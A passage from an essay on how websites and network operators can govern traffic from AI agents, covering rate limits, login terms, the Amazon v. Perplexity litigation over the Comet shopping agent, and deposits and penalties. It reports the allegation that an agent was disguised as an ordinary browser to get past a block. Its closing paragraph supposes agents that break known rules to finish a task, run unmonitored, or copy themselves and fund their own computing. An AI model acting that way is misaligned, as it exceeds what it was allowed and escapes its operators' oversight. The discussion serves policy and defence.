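A network operator sees traffic to many sites, so it may notice a client that sends each of 10,000 sites too little traffic to look harmful to any of them. But blocking can backfire. If the operator recognises agents by the names they give, it blocks agents that identify themselves and lets through those that pose as ordinary browsers. Developers then have a reason to disguise their agents, which makes every other kind of enforcement harder. A rate limit for agents that identify themselves, with a stricter one for clients that don't, would reverse this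 incentive.

### Contracts and Amazon v. Perplexity

A service can also write limits into its terms of use. Once a trusted customer has accepted a business's terms, Reid and colleagues treat the customer's agent as part of a federation in which the business sets the rules. A website that requires a login can therefore make part of the open internet easier to govern. The terms do little to constrain visitors who never sign in, or customers who ignore the rules and can easily open another account.

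Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser raised the harder question of whom a service can hold responsible when a customer uses another company's agent. Comet can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says the two companies had agreed to pause such shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon then sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, citing "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken a computer-hacking law.

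On 4 August 2026, the 9th Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. It found that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers through the agent, so Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claim. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that the court was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. Later that month, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The August decision concerned only the temporary ban, and the lawsuit was still before the trial court.

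The court's reasoning fits the idea that an agent's principal should be responsible for what it does. But it could leave a site with nobody to sue under the hacking law, which requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. If 1,000 users' agents each cost a site $10, the total loss is $10,000, but each user's share is far below the threshold. The company that designed the agent could prevent the whole loss with one update, yet under the court's reasoning it may not count as the party that accessed the site.

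The site could suspend those users' accounts if it could tell who was using the agent, but it would then lose 1,000 customers. The case was also about access to customers' accounts rather than overload, so it offers little guidance on when heavy use becomes unlawful.

### Who bears the cost of enforcement

Whoever can block agents can use that power for other purposes. Amazon said that Comet created security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep customers looking at its advertisements, which agents don't see. Both could be right. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the appeals court said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

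A network operator that both blocks crawlers and handles payments for access has a similar conflict of interest. The risk is smaller when a service bases its limits on measured load and applies them equally to its own agents. For example, a shop can protect its servers by slowing every client that sends more than ten requests a second. Load can't explain barring a rival's agent that sends one request a minute, though security might.

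Deposits and other enforcement measures burden small users more than large ones. A deposit of 50, refundable after a year of good conduct, would meet the deterrence condition in the earlier example. If the service wrongly keeps 2% of deposits, an honest client's expected loss is only 1. A large company would hardly notice the deposit, but a student with a hobby project might not be able to pay it. Bandara and colleagues see the same problem among publishers, since a large newspaper has engineers to set up access tiers and an independent journalist with a blog does not. They suggest that blogging platforms build in tools for this that everyone can use. A service could also admit small users without a deposit at a very low rate limit, so that anyone creating extra identities would gain little from each one.

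Penalties also deter only people who weigh the consequences. A programmer who forgot to give a loop a stopping point never decided to break a limit, so a larger fine would not have prevented that mistake, though it might persuade the firm to test its agents better. Penalties work best on violations caused by competition between principals, because firms do weigh the penalty against the gain. When an agent puts its task above a rule it knows, the penalty has to work through the owner, who may not learn of the violation until the damage is done.

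Some agents, such as forgotten sub-agents, may have no owner monitoring them. Reid and colleagues also describe the more distant possibility of agents that copy themselves and pay for their own computing. A fine or a warning would have no effect in either case. The service can still refuse their requests, and before starting an agent, an organisation can cap its spending and the number of copies it may create.
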